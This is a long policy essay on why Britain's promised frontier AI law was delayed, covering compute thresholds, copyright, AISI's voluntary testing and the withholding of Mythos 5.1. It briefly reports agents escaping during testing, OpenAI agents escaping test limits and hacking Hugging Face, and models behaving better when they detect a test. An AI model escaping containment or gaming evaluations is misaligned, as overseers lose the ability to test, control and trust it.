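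At a G7 meeting in 2026, AI executives proposed a framework of common standards in which companies would share some oversight with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if the standards are enforceable and governments and civil society also help set them. A shared standard would make it cheaper for developers to comply in many countries at once, but they could still ignore it if it weren't enforced.

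### A smaller group

Liam Byrne instead proposes that the United Kingdom, Europe, India, Canada and Japan set joint standards. The advantage over the G20 is that neither the United States nor China could veto them. In the invented example, a few markets with the same rules were enough to keep the developer. Byrne's group includes the EU, whose rules developers already have to follow.

But the group would start from very different laws. The EU can fine developers, while Japan has no binding law that covers general-purpose AI, though Schwab and colleagues were told that Japanese companies treat ministry guidance as mandatory. India has separated incident reporting from penalties to encourage companies to report. Canada has a safety institute but no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose models.

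A joint standard would therefore be cheapest for developers if the other four adopted the EU's duties or very similar ones. Britain might find that politically hard to accept, and India and Japan have chosen lighter approaches. A compromise that differed from EU law could be worse than no joint standard, because developers would have to comply with both.

The members could start with something smaller. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share information on frontier risks, explore coordinated evaluations and work together on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Governments could also put a common standard into their purchasing contracts, much as Japan uses procurement guidelines. That would need less legislation but bind only companies that want to sell to the state.

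### Talks and domestic law

Critics can reasonably object that international talks give ministers a respectable reason not to legislate. If Britain waits for the compact, it needs no bill before November 2027. If Washington then refuses to sign, ministers can say the conditions for a law are still unmet.

The government's best reply is that most frontier developers are outside the jurisdiction of Britain and its likely partners. Narayan added in October that capable models are increasingly "distributed openly", so no country can isolate itself. He was right about open models, because a British law could do little once people around the world had downloaded the files. The reply also holds for work inside developers' own laboratories, because a company in San Francisco that uses AI to build its next model may not be selling anything in Britain yet.

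The argument for waiting for other governments is much weaker for models on sale in Britain. The EU's AI Act already binds foreign developers that sell in the EU, and it even covers models whose outputs are used there, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposes powers that could apply to foreign AI companies when they supply essential services.

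Governments would still need a bill even if they reached an agreement. The G20 cannot fine a developer or demand its test results, so each member would have to give its own authorities those powers. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of the gaps in their laws now without limiting what a later agreement might require.

A minister worried only about acting alone could introduce a bill whose duties start when, say, three other large markets adopt equivalent ones. Developers would have no reason to leave in the meantime, and other governments would have better evidence that Britain meant to act. British ministers have not publicly proposed anything like this, which suggests fear of acting alone is only part of their reason for waiting.

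They might also have a diplomatic reason. Washington could treat even a conditional bill as a provocation and refuse to discuss the compact. That risk would matter more if American agreement looked likely, but Trump has given little sign of it. Britain could reach the end of 2027 with neither a compact nor a bill.

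## Were the laws too hard to draft, or crowded out by other business?

British ministers have rarely said that the promised bill was too hard to write or that Parliament had no time for it. In the Lords debate of June 2026, Lord Harper asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, why the government had changed its approach, and pointed out that she had seven minutes left to explain. According to Hansard, she replied that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. That is a reason to prefer a different kind of regulation. But few ministers would volunteer that their officials couldn't work out how to write a bill, so her answer doesn't rule out drafting problems.

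### What a drafter has to decide

Government lawyers can't draft a law until ministers tell them what it should do. For frontier AI, ministers have to decide which models the law covers, which company is responsible for each, when the duties apply, how safe a model must be, and who can stop a release.

Responsibility is hard to assign because companies build on one another's models. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, a start-up fine-tunes the model for chemistry research, and a distributor sells the result to laboratories. If somebody then uses the model to make a poison, the start-up's changes may be the cause, although the developer did nearly all the training. Under a rough test in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.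 The test is clear, but it would miss a company that strips the safeguards out of an open-weight model, because that takes far less computation.

Release is the simplest stage to regulate because it is a public event with a date. But a model can do harm before release, as the agents that escaped during testing in the summer of 2026 showed. Rules for training and internal use are harder to write because developers run many experiments that never become products, and a model keeps changing during training. A law could set a few checkpoints, such as the start of a very large training run and the day staff begin using the model for the company's own work.

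The hardest choice is probably how safe a model has to be. A regulator can't easily check a numerical standard. If a tester runs *n* independent tasks without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 tasks without a failure. A model that met this standard could still fail up to 10,000 times in a billion tasks. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model does not behave better when it can detect a test.

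A drafter can avoid setting a number by requiring "reasonable care", which leaves a court to decide afterwards what was reasonable, or by holding each company to its own safety plan, as California does.

A law also has to give someone the power to stop a release. A minister can act quickly but may be thinking about investment or an election, while a court protects the company better but usually takes longer. Under British workplace safety law, an inspector who sees a risk of serious injury can prohibit an activity at once, and the company can appeal to a tribunal afterwards. A similar compromise could work for a model on a developer's own servers, but regulators cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

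### Why compute thresholds age

Most frontier AI laws use a compute threshold to define which models they cover. The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or word pieces in its training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

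A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is between the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and the 10²⁶ threshold in California and South Korea. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

The formula already gives different results depending on which parameters are counted, because many newer models use only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold, while counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵, well over it. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the computation performed, but a carelessly worded definition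 could produce the larger one.

Even a careful definition becomes less accurate over time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match the 400-billion-parameter model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 months. Epoch also estimated that the computation used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, the largest new models would reach a threshold set at ten times the computation of today's largest model after about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore comes to cover many models that are no longer near the frontier, while missing models trained with less computation that are just as capable as those it was written for.

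Developers can also improve a model in ways that a count of the computation used in initial training leaves out. They can fine-tune it, train it on a larger model's output, or let it do more computation while it answers a question.

Legislators have several ways to keep a threshold up to date. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk. In Britain, ministers would probably need a "Henry VIII power", which lets them amend an act through regulations that Parliament examines much less closely than a bill. Lord Tarassenko, who wanted expert advice from a statutory AISI, was willing to use such powers. In the same debate, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, warned that a different bill's powers to disapply laws could become a "Henry VIII power grab".

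Britain could also designate companies instead of models. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the competition regulator, the CMA, decides which technology companies have lasting market power and writes rules for each. This approach would suit a promise about a "handful of companies". It can also work on a foreign company. Lord Black of Brentwood, who chairs a newspaper trade body, told the Lords in June 2026 that Google was giving publishers more control over the use of their work after the CMA introduced such rules.

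### Ten gaps and the laws that could help fill them

The ten gaps listed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report amount to an outline of what a bill could cover. For each gap, the table adds a question a drafter would face and an existing British rule on a comparable problem.

| Gap the committee identified | A question for the drafter | An existing rule to start from |
| --- | --- | --- |
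| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | How low must a risk be if nobody can measure it? | Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable" |
| Statutory access to models | Do testers get the weights, or only what a customer sees? | Ofcom can require tests of online platforms' systems |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Who chooses the auditor, and who pays? | Financial regulators can order an outside expert's report at a firm's expense |
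| Controls on internal use, training and containment | When does an experiment become internal use? | Laboratories must notify a regulator of certain work with genetically modified organisms |
| Safety evidence before release | How long can a review take? | Medicines need a licence before sale |
| Incident reporting | Does a near miss count? | Operators of essential services must report serious incidents within 72 hours |
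| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Can the company appeal first? | Safety inspectors can prohibit dangerous work at once |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | What if the weights are already available abroad? | Releasing modified organisms into the environment needs consent |
| Liability and redress | How does a victim prove what the model did? | Producers are liable for defective goods without proof of fault |
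| Protection for whistleblowers | Does it cover staff abroad? | Employment law protects workers who disclose dangers |

None of these rules would transfer to AI unchanged. For example, it is unclear whether the law on defective goods covers software. But there is some precedent for filling every gap, and some gaps are much easier to fill than others. Even before anyone knows what a safe model looks like, Parliament could require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and give AISI access to models. It would need that knowledge to define acceptable harm or set a test for pre-release evidence, and AISI's leaders told the prime minister in November 2026 that there was little reliable evidence for current safety techniques. The difficulty of drafting is therefore a good reason to keep the bill short, but it does little to justify not introducing one.

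The committee also suggested a broader approach, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 places a similar duty on employers. A general duty goes out of date more slowly than a fixed number, because what is reasonably practicable changes with the technology. But developers would find it harder to know in advance what the duty required, which is close to Governor Hochul's complaint about the original RAISE Act. Britain dealt with this problem in workplaces by letting the regulator issue codes of practice, which it can revise without a new act and which courts take into account.

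### The case for waiting

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, governments can still change its course but don't know which rules they need. By the time they know, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. A government that legislates early may pass the wrong rule, and that rule can last because a regulator has hired staff to enforce it and companies have paid to comply.

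ChatGPT made both Canada's AIDA and the first draft of the EU's AI Act outdated, and compute thresholds may be outdated too. A British act passed in 2025 might well have covered the wrong models or ignored agents.

The planned British bill would have been harder still to draft because it concerned models that did not yet exist, so officials could not have tested its clauses on one. In published evidence to a parliamentary committee, one witness quoted the government as saying the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and objected that such a narrow bill would do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

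People who want an AI law also disagree about what it should do. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that a frontier AI bill is justified only alongside more money for existing regulators and a plan to close other gaps in the law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) goes much further, calling for a single regulator and rules for the whole supply chain. A short bill on testing would have satisfied neither the institute nor the committee.

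In the June 2026 debate, Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer, proposed that the government use the time to set up a commission. Her model was the committee on embryo research and fertility treatment that the government set up in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Warnock's committee reported in 1984 and Parliament legislated in 1990. One of its recommendations, a ban on growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, was still British law more than thirty years later.

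The 14-day limit on embryo research is in some ways as arbitrary as a compute threshold, but it has lasted much better. It roughly matches a stage in an embryo's development, and embryos develop at the same speed as they did in 1984. A compute threshold is based on the AI industry's current methods, which the industry is trying to improve. This suggests drafters should put the duties in the act and the numbers in regulations with a fixed review date.

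The Warnock example also weakens the government's argument that uncertainty is a reason to wait. Ministers set up no such commission for frontier AI and never opened the consultation they had promised, so they learned less from two years of waiting than they could have. Lady Harding herself called doing nothing "really dangerous" and thought it would lead to demands to ban AI, as it had with social media.

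### Texts that already exist

People outside government can write an AI bill, as Lord Holmes did with his private member's bill. It would create an AI Authority to keep existing regulators aligned and look for gaps between them, according to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* shows that the bill reached its third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024, twelve days before Sunak called an election. Lord Holmes introduced it again on 4 March 2025, but Westminster Brief lists no progress beyond first reading. The bill is short partly because it leaves most of the detail to ministers, and it does not concentrate on frontier developers.

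In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a more drastic text, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* sets out three purposes: preventing the development of superintelligence in Britain, monitoring and restricting its precursors, and making progress towards an international ban.

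More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were still considering narrower measures on national security risks.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a related proposal, shows how hard definitions can be to draft. It defines superintelligence as AI that can threaten a country's security on its own, "escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This describes the danger clearly, but it has two problems as a legal test. A developer might not know that a model met the definition until the harm had happened, and the word "and" would exclude a model that could escape its operators and damage national security but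 not upset international relations. The campaigners could fix the wording, but would still need a way to recognise such a system in advance.

The private members' bills therefore show only that a bill can be written, since their sponsors never had to make one work. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is better evidence of how hard such laws are to draft. On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would look at using the bill and the wider cyber rules to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses, including cases where AI systems evade human oversight. A week later, ministers tabled a clause on AI incidents, Telecompaper reported. By 24 November the Commons was already considering the Lords' changes to the bill, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications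 challenges* (2026).

Officials may have started on the clause well before October. They also saved time by leaving the details to consultation and regulations. Smith complained that ministers had added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left little chance for scrutiny. Even so, the government could produce legal text on a difficult AI problem when it wanted to. Ministers could have used the same method for a short testing bill, in which the act would create a power to require access to models and regulations would set the compute threshold.

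### How copyright made the bill harder

The dispute that brought copyright into the AI bill began over a different bill. In October 2024 the government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered areas such as digital identity and the sharing of customer data but contained no rules on training AI. That December, ministers opened a separate consultation, in which they favoured letting AI companies train on copyright works unless the owner opted out.

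Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, resisted by proposing amendments to the data bill that would make AI companies disclose which copyright works they had used. The Lords passed a version in January 2025, and the Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed it. The bill then went back and forth between the two Houses. On 12 May peers voted for a disclosure requirement by 272 to 125. By 4 June the government had lost five such votes. A week later the Lords gave way, and the bill became law on 19 June without the disclosure duty. Ministers instead had to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

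Newspapers reported Peter Kyle's plan for a "comprehensive" AI bill on 7 June, in the middle of this dispute. The plan may have helped him get the data bill through, because ministers could tell peers that another chance to legislate on copyright was coming. But it changed who would fight over the AI bill, because copyright set the AI industry against the creative industries, and each side thought its business was at risk.

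The copyright rules were also harder to settle. A clause could require AI companies to license everything they copied, let them copy unless an owner objected, or only make them disclose what they had used. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords in June 2026 that AI developers and content owners had already signed 274 commercial licensing agreements, which he took as proof that licensing works. An AI company could reply that a few hundred contracts with large publishers do not make it easier to license material from millions of small websites whose owners are hard to find.

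Ministers might have had trouble keeping copyright out of even a short AI bill. Members can only propose amendments within a bill's scope, so a narrow bill on safety testing would have offered some protection. But the data bill had not been about AI training either, and copyright had held it up for months. That could easily have made the government's business managers nervous about any bill with AI in its title.

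Copyright is the drafting problem that best fits the events of June 2025, when the bill's scope grew and its date slipped by about a year. It does not explain the delay of the previous winter, when ministers were still keeping copyright separate. Nothing forced them to keep copyright and the testing duty together after the data bill had passed. They could have gone back to the testing duty that autumn and dealt with copyright when their report was ready.

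### How often governments keep their promises

Governments keep more of their promises than many voters think. In a 2009 review of research on North America and Europe, François Pétry and Benoît Collette found that parties fulfilled 67 per cent of their election pledges on average. In a larger 2017 study, Robert Thomson, Terry Royed and colleagues compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that parties governing alone fulfilled the largest share. Royed had earlier found that Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain at least partly carried out more than 80 per cent of its pledges.

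Labour governs alone with a large majority, so a reasonable starting assumption is that it will fulfil around 80 per cent of its pledges. One in five would then go unfulfilled without any special explanation, and the frontier AI law could simply be one of these.

A starting point of 80 per cent is too optimistic for an AI law, because pledges to keep something as it is are easier to fulfil than pledges to create a new system of regulation. But researchers usually count fulfilled pledges at the end of a government's term, and this Parliament can last until July 2029, so the government could still fulfil this one.

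Governments introduce the bills they list in a King's Speech even more reliably. The November 2023 speech listed 21 bills, six of them left over from the previous session. The session lasted less than seven months before the general election, yet ministers put a bill or a draft before Parliament for all but one. The exception, a law on protecting public venues from terrorism, already existed as a draft, and Labour introduced it in September 2024. One short session is a small sample, but the result isn't surprising, since departments have normally settled the policy before a bill is listed.

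The frontier AI law was never on the list of planned bills. The King promised only to "seek" legislation, a much weaker signal than listing a bill, which makes the delay less surprising. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) reports that in November 2025, sixteen months after the speech, a minister told the Lords that she could not confirm the timing of any AI bill. The bill still had no place in the timetable, so other business could not have displaced it.

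### The Online Safety Act's timetable

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the usual British example of a slow technology law. It gave Ofcom, the communications regulator, power over social media and search companies. The Conservatives promised a new legal framework for online companies in their 2017 manifesto, and the government published a white paper setting out its plans for the law in April 2019. The right-hand column of the table shows when a frontier AI law would reach each stage at the same pace, counting from Labour's manifesto of June 2024.

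| Stage | Online safety | Months after the manifesto | Same point for frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifesto | May 2017 | 0 | June 2024 |
| First consultation paper | October 2017 | 5 | November 2024 |
| White paper | April 2019 | 23 | May 2026 |
| Draft bill | May 2021 | 48 | June 2028 |
| Introduction | March 2022 | 58 | April 2029 |
| Royal Assent | October 2023 | 77 | November 2030 |
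| First main safety duties in force | March 2025 | 94 | April 2032 |

By this very slow standard, the lack of a frontier AI bill in December 2026 was not unusual. It was more unusual that the promise had not led to a consultation or a white paper. Online safety had been through both by the equivalent date, so companies and campaigners knew roughly what the government wanted and could argue about it.

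The online safety timetable also suggests that broad bills take longer. The act covers tens of thousands of services, and MPs spent years arguing over whether platforms should have to deal with content that was legal but harmful to adults. Ministers dropped most of that proposal in late 2022. A duty on a handful of developers to submit models for testing would raise few questions about free speech and should take much less time. The "comprehensive" bill that ministers planned in June 2025 would have been closer to the Online Safety Act because it combined several large disputes. At that act's pace, it would have reached Parliament a few months before the last possible date for the next election.

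### Parliamentary time and changes of minister

Parliamentary time is limited. Departments bid for places in each session's programme, and a cabinet committee turns down many bids. A bill with unsettled policy is easy to refuse because it will need many amendments and may embarrass the government. Drafting trouble and lack of time can therefore reinforce each other, because a department that hasn't decided what it wants loses its place to a department with a more settled bill.

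But the government controls most of Parliament's time, so a shortage usually means that ministers preferred other bills. The first session of this Parliament lasted nearly two years instead of the usual one. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Parliament passed an emergency law in one day to let the business secretary direct steel companies to keep their furnaces running. Nobody would want to write a frontier AI law that fast, but the steel law shows how quickly a short bill can pass when ministers think it urgent. In 2026 ministers also found room for the regulating for growth bill, which would let companies test new products, including AI, under relaxed rules.

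Changes of minister probably explain less of the delay than they seem to. A new secretary of state needs time to learn the subject and often wants to review a predecessor's plans. But the online safety law passed even though four prime ministers and five secretaries of state held office between the white paper and Royal Assent. The AI bill missed its first two dates while Kyle was still in charge of it, and he had described its main duties himself before the election. Turnover may account for some of the delay after September 2025, and the abolition of his old department in July 2026 probably added to it.

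A government that supports a law but has no time to introduce it can back a private member's bill instead. In December 2019 the Conservatives promised an employment bill, which they repeatedly said they would introduce when parliamentary time allowed. They never did, but in 2023 they backed several private members' bills that put parts of it into law, including unpaid leave for carers and fair treatment of tips. Labour ministers could have offered the same help to Lord Tarassenko, whose bill to give AISI a statutory basis failed to win a place in the ballot. He asked them to "allocate some bandwidth" to the question, and the minister replied that the government was proud of AISI and would fund it.

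## Do safety institutes and voluntary commitments take the place of law?

The minister came close to arguing against the promised bill when she told Lord Tarassenko that the government was proud of AISI and would fund it. The bill that ministers reportedly planned in 2024 would mainly have required companies to do what several leading ones already did, and a law adds little if the testing happens anyway.

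Others see AISI as groundwork for a law. A regulator can't judge whether a model is dangerous without people who know how to test one, and AISI has been hiring such people since 2023. A government that builds the institute first might therefore write a better law later.

Both views could be right, but they lead to different expectations. In September 2026 a company released a major model that AISI had not tested. If ministers had put off the bill because voluntary testing was working, that release should have made them keener on the bill.

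### How AISI gets its models

That month, Narayan told Parliament that AISI exists to understand what the most advanced models can do, help developers make them safer before release, and give the government independent evidence.

AISI gets access to models by agreement. Typically, a developer lets AISI's staff use a nearly finished model for a limited time, sometimes with safeguards switched off, and AISI tells the developer what it found. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development. Anthropic also credited those researchers with finding a weakness that led the company to redesign some of its safeguards. Anthropic was getting free expert testing, which is a reason to cooperate whether or not a law is coming.

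Ministers can learn things from the tests that they could not learn from a company's published safety plan. In April 2026 AISI found that a preview of Mythos was the first model to finish its simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In May AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

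But AISI can't compel anyone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The last may matter most. Suppose AISI concluded that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but the developer thought its safeguards were good enough. AISI could warn ministers or publish its results, but the developer could still release the model the same day. AISI would also know that an embarrassing report might make the developer less willing to share its next model.

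AISI's access to models was patchy from the start. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a Commons committee found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, despite the agreement at the Bletchley summit. The MPs wanted the next government to identify any companies that had refused access.

Parliament also has less hold over AISI than it usually has over a statutory regulator. On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left his committee's meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when MPs would be away. His letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), describes the meeting as central to the committee's inquiry.

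### How well companies kept their promises

Access for AISI is one of many voluntary commitments AI companies have made. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on how far their public conduct matched these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

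The scores could reflect only what companies disclosed. A company might guard its weights well and sensibly not say how, so the weights are probably more secure than the 17 per cent suggests. The low figure does show that outsiders can check little of that security.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Twenty eventually signed up, and twelve had published a framework by the end of 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues graded those twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and gave them between 8 and 35 per cent. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52 per cent. A law could therefore require much more than most companies promise without requiring anything untried.

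Low scores don't prove that a law would do better, since companies can also comply badly with a law. California's SB 53 has bound large developers to their own safety plans for less than a year, and a company can protect itself by writing a vague plan.

In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (4 September 2026), Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, and whether he was considering statutory requirements. Narayan's statement to Parliament three days later proposed no new law for frontier developers.

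### The release of Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time any developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. That is hard to reconcile with what MPs found in 2024. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) makes the more cautious claim that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations.

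Comparable American organisations reportedly did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and the Cabinet Office did not criticise the company. A spokesperson pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

British officials reportedly feared that American companies were turning protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected this to continue, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He said it would be "unserious" for a British strategy to rely on AISI for more than another two years. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that depends on companies' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory.

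Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. The Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, so outsiders could not compare its standards with AISI's.

The evidence of American pressure became much stronger later in the month. On 25 September, Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. Stan quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

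On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By the next day, Narayan was saying that AISI would keep its access to models before release (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

#### What a legal duty would have changed

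A British testing duty might have helped in September, when the White House had reportedly made only a request and Anthropic could have replied that British law left it no choice. The duty would have helped much less in June, when the Commerce Department's export controls had legal force. A company that can't obey both governments will probably obey Washington and stop offering the model in Britain.

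The duty would also have needed a careful definition of release, since Mythos 5.1 went only to approved partners. The EU has the same difficulty. It can fine a developer for failing to make a model available for evaluation, but CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* raises the question of whether the EU has any remit over Mythos. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it still did not have Mythos 5.1. This is weak evidence about the EU's legal powers, because the Commission holds them, not the agency.

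British ministers still introduced no bill after the loss of access, and by December Jonathan Reynolds was rejecting a testing duty outright. This is some evidence against the idea that they had held the bill back because voluntary testing was working well enough.

### Would a regulator cost AISI its access?

The argument that AISI discourages legislation fits ministers' behaviour better if their motive is to protect the institute's early access to American models. Constantin describes a December 2026 Guardian report that officials feared a new regulator could end that access. Ministers could believe that voluntary testing is unreliable and still not want to put it at risk.

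The fear is reasonable, since people tell more to someone who can't punish them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, because many would not have trusted the aviation regulator, which can suspend their licences. AI developers show AISI weaknesses they have not published. If AISI could fine them for those weaknesses, their lawyers would want to check everything they sent.

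But this is mainly an argument against making AISI the regulator. MPs have proposed keeping the two separate, and the Tony Blair Institute has argued that AISI should become an independent technical body outside government departments, with no regulatory role. A separate regulator could then order a company to submit a model for AISI to test.

Separation would not completely reassure companies, because AISI's findings might still reach the regulator. Parliament would have to decide which findings AISI must pass on, perhaps only those that show a serious danger. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can already demand evidence by law, but it investigates to prevent accidents and does not apportion blame. AISI could likewise have a right to see models without any power to fine their developers.

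The fear may not explain the earlier delays, because the report dates from December 2026 and nothing published shows that officials had the same worry when the bill missed its first two dates. AISI lost access in the autumn while Britain had no AI regulator, so officials could have concluded that avoiding regulation had not protected it. But an official who has just got the access back may not want to risk it again, particularly as AISI had recently used it to find that two OpenAI models could break its hardest hacking test in five hours.

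### Institutes in other countries

Australia's new AI safety institute may seem to have taken the place of a law. The plan that dropped the mandatory guardrails in December 2025 also set out the role of the institute, for which the government had promised A$29.9 million, IAPP reported. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions expected the institute to help ensure that companies complied with all Australian laws before their products went on the market, but it had no power to make them comply. An institute can make a policy look more like regulation than it is, even to people who want regulation.

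But eleven months later, the same government promised six duties and a regulator that would work with the institute. If the institute took the place of a law, it did so for less than a year. The institute might make the promised law easier to enforce, because the regulator wouldn't have to find all its own evaluators.

Other countries don't show a consistent pattern either. South Korea and Canada both opened safety institutes in November 2024. South Korea passed its AI Basic Act the next month, while Canada's AIDA lapsed in January 2025 for unrelated reasons. California and New York legislated without a testing institute of their own, which may be one reason their laws require documents and incident reports but don't make companies submit models to the state.

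### How the threat of a law works

Voluntary cooperation may depend on the prospect of a law. In a 2008 article, *Legislative Threats*, the legal scholar Guy Halfteck argued that legislators can change how companies behave without passing anything, because companies will act to prevent a law they dislike. The same year, Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert found that the threat of legislation was an important reason for companies in the European plastics and paper industries to regulate themselves. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy". Companies bargain with the state as if they were its equals, but they know it could impose rules if the bargaining failed.

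Video games are a well-known example of self-regulation taking the place of law. In December 1993 American senators held hearings on violent games, and early in 1994 they introduced a bill to create a federal body to oversee ratings. The industry set up its own ratings board that year, and the bill went no further. A count of lapsed bills would treat this one as a failure, although the senators got most of what they wanted. The same could be true of a frontier AI bill if companies accepted testing to avoid it.

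A simple model shows when a threat should work. A company can cooperate with a voluntary scheme or refuse. Four numbers matter:

- V, the cost of cooperating;
- L, the cost to the company if the law passes;
- p, the chance of the law if the company refuses;
- q, the chance of the law if it cooperates.

If the company cooperates, it pays V and still runs some risk of the law, so its expected cost is V + qL. If it refuses, its expected cost is pL. It therefore cooperates when V + qL is less than pL, or:

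V < (p − q) × L

Suppose cooperating costs a company 10, the law would cost it 100, and cooperating cuts the chance of the law from 0.5 to 0.1. The expected saving from cooperating is 0.4 × 100 = 40, which is more than 10, so the company cooperates. Now suppose the government misses several of its own deadlines, and the company comes to believe the chance of a law is only 0.15 even if it refuses to cooperate. The expected saving falls to (0.15 − 0.1) × 100 = 5, and the company stops cooperating. With these numbers, the threat stops working once the chance of a law without cooperation falls to 0.2.

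The American senators made their threat more believable by introducing a bill. British ministers had only a promise.

On this model, the British threat may also have been weak from the start. Cooperating helps a company only if it makes the law less likely, and in 2024 ministers were reportedly planning to make testing compulsory even though several companies already allowed it. If the bill was coming whatever the companies did, p and q were equal and the right-hand side was zero, so the threat gave companies no reason to cooperate.

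The number of companies matters too. If ten companies share models and one stops, its refusal might raise the chance of a law only from 0.10 to 0.14. The right-hand side is then 4, so each company would rather let the others cooperate. This should be less of a problem with a "handful" of developers, because ministers would notice if one refused.

### Does the 2026 record fit?

The model seems to fit only some of the events of 2026. It fits the King's Speech in May, which had no AI bill, and Anthropic's release in September of an AI model that AISI had not tested. But a fading threat of British legislation does not easily explain several other events that year.

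| Event in 2026 | If the fading British threat was the cause | If American pressure was the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic lets AISI test the Mythos preview by April | Surprising, because the bill had already missed two dates | Fits, as there was no known American objection |
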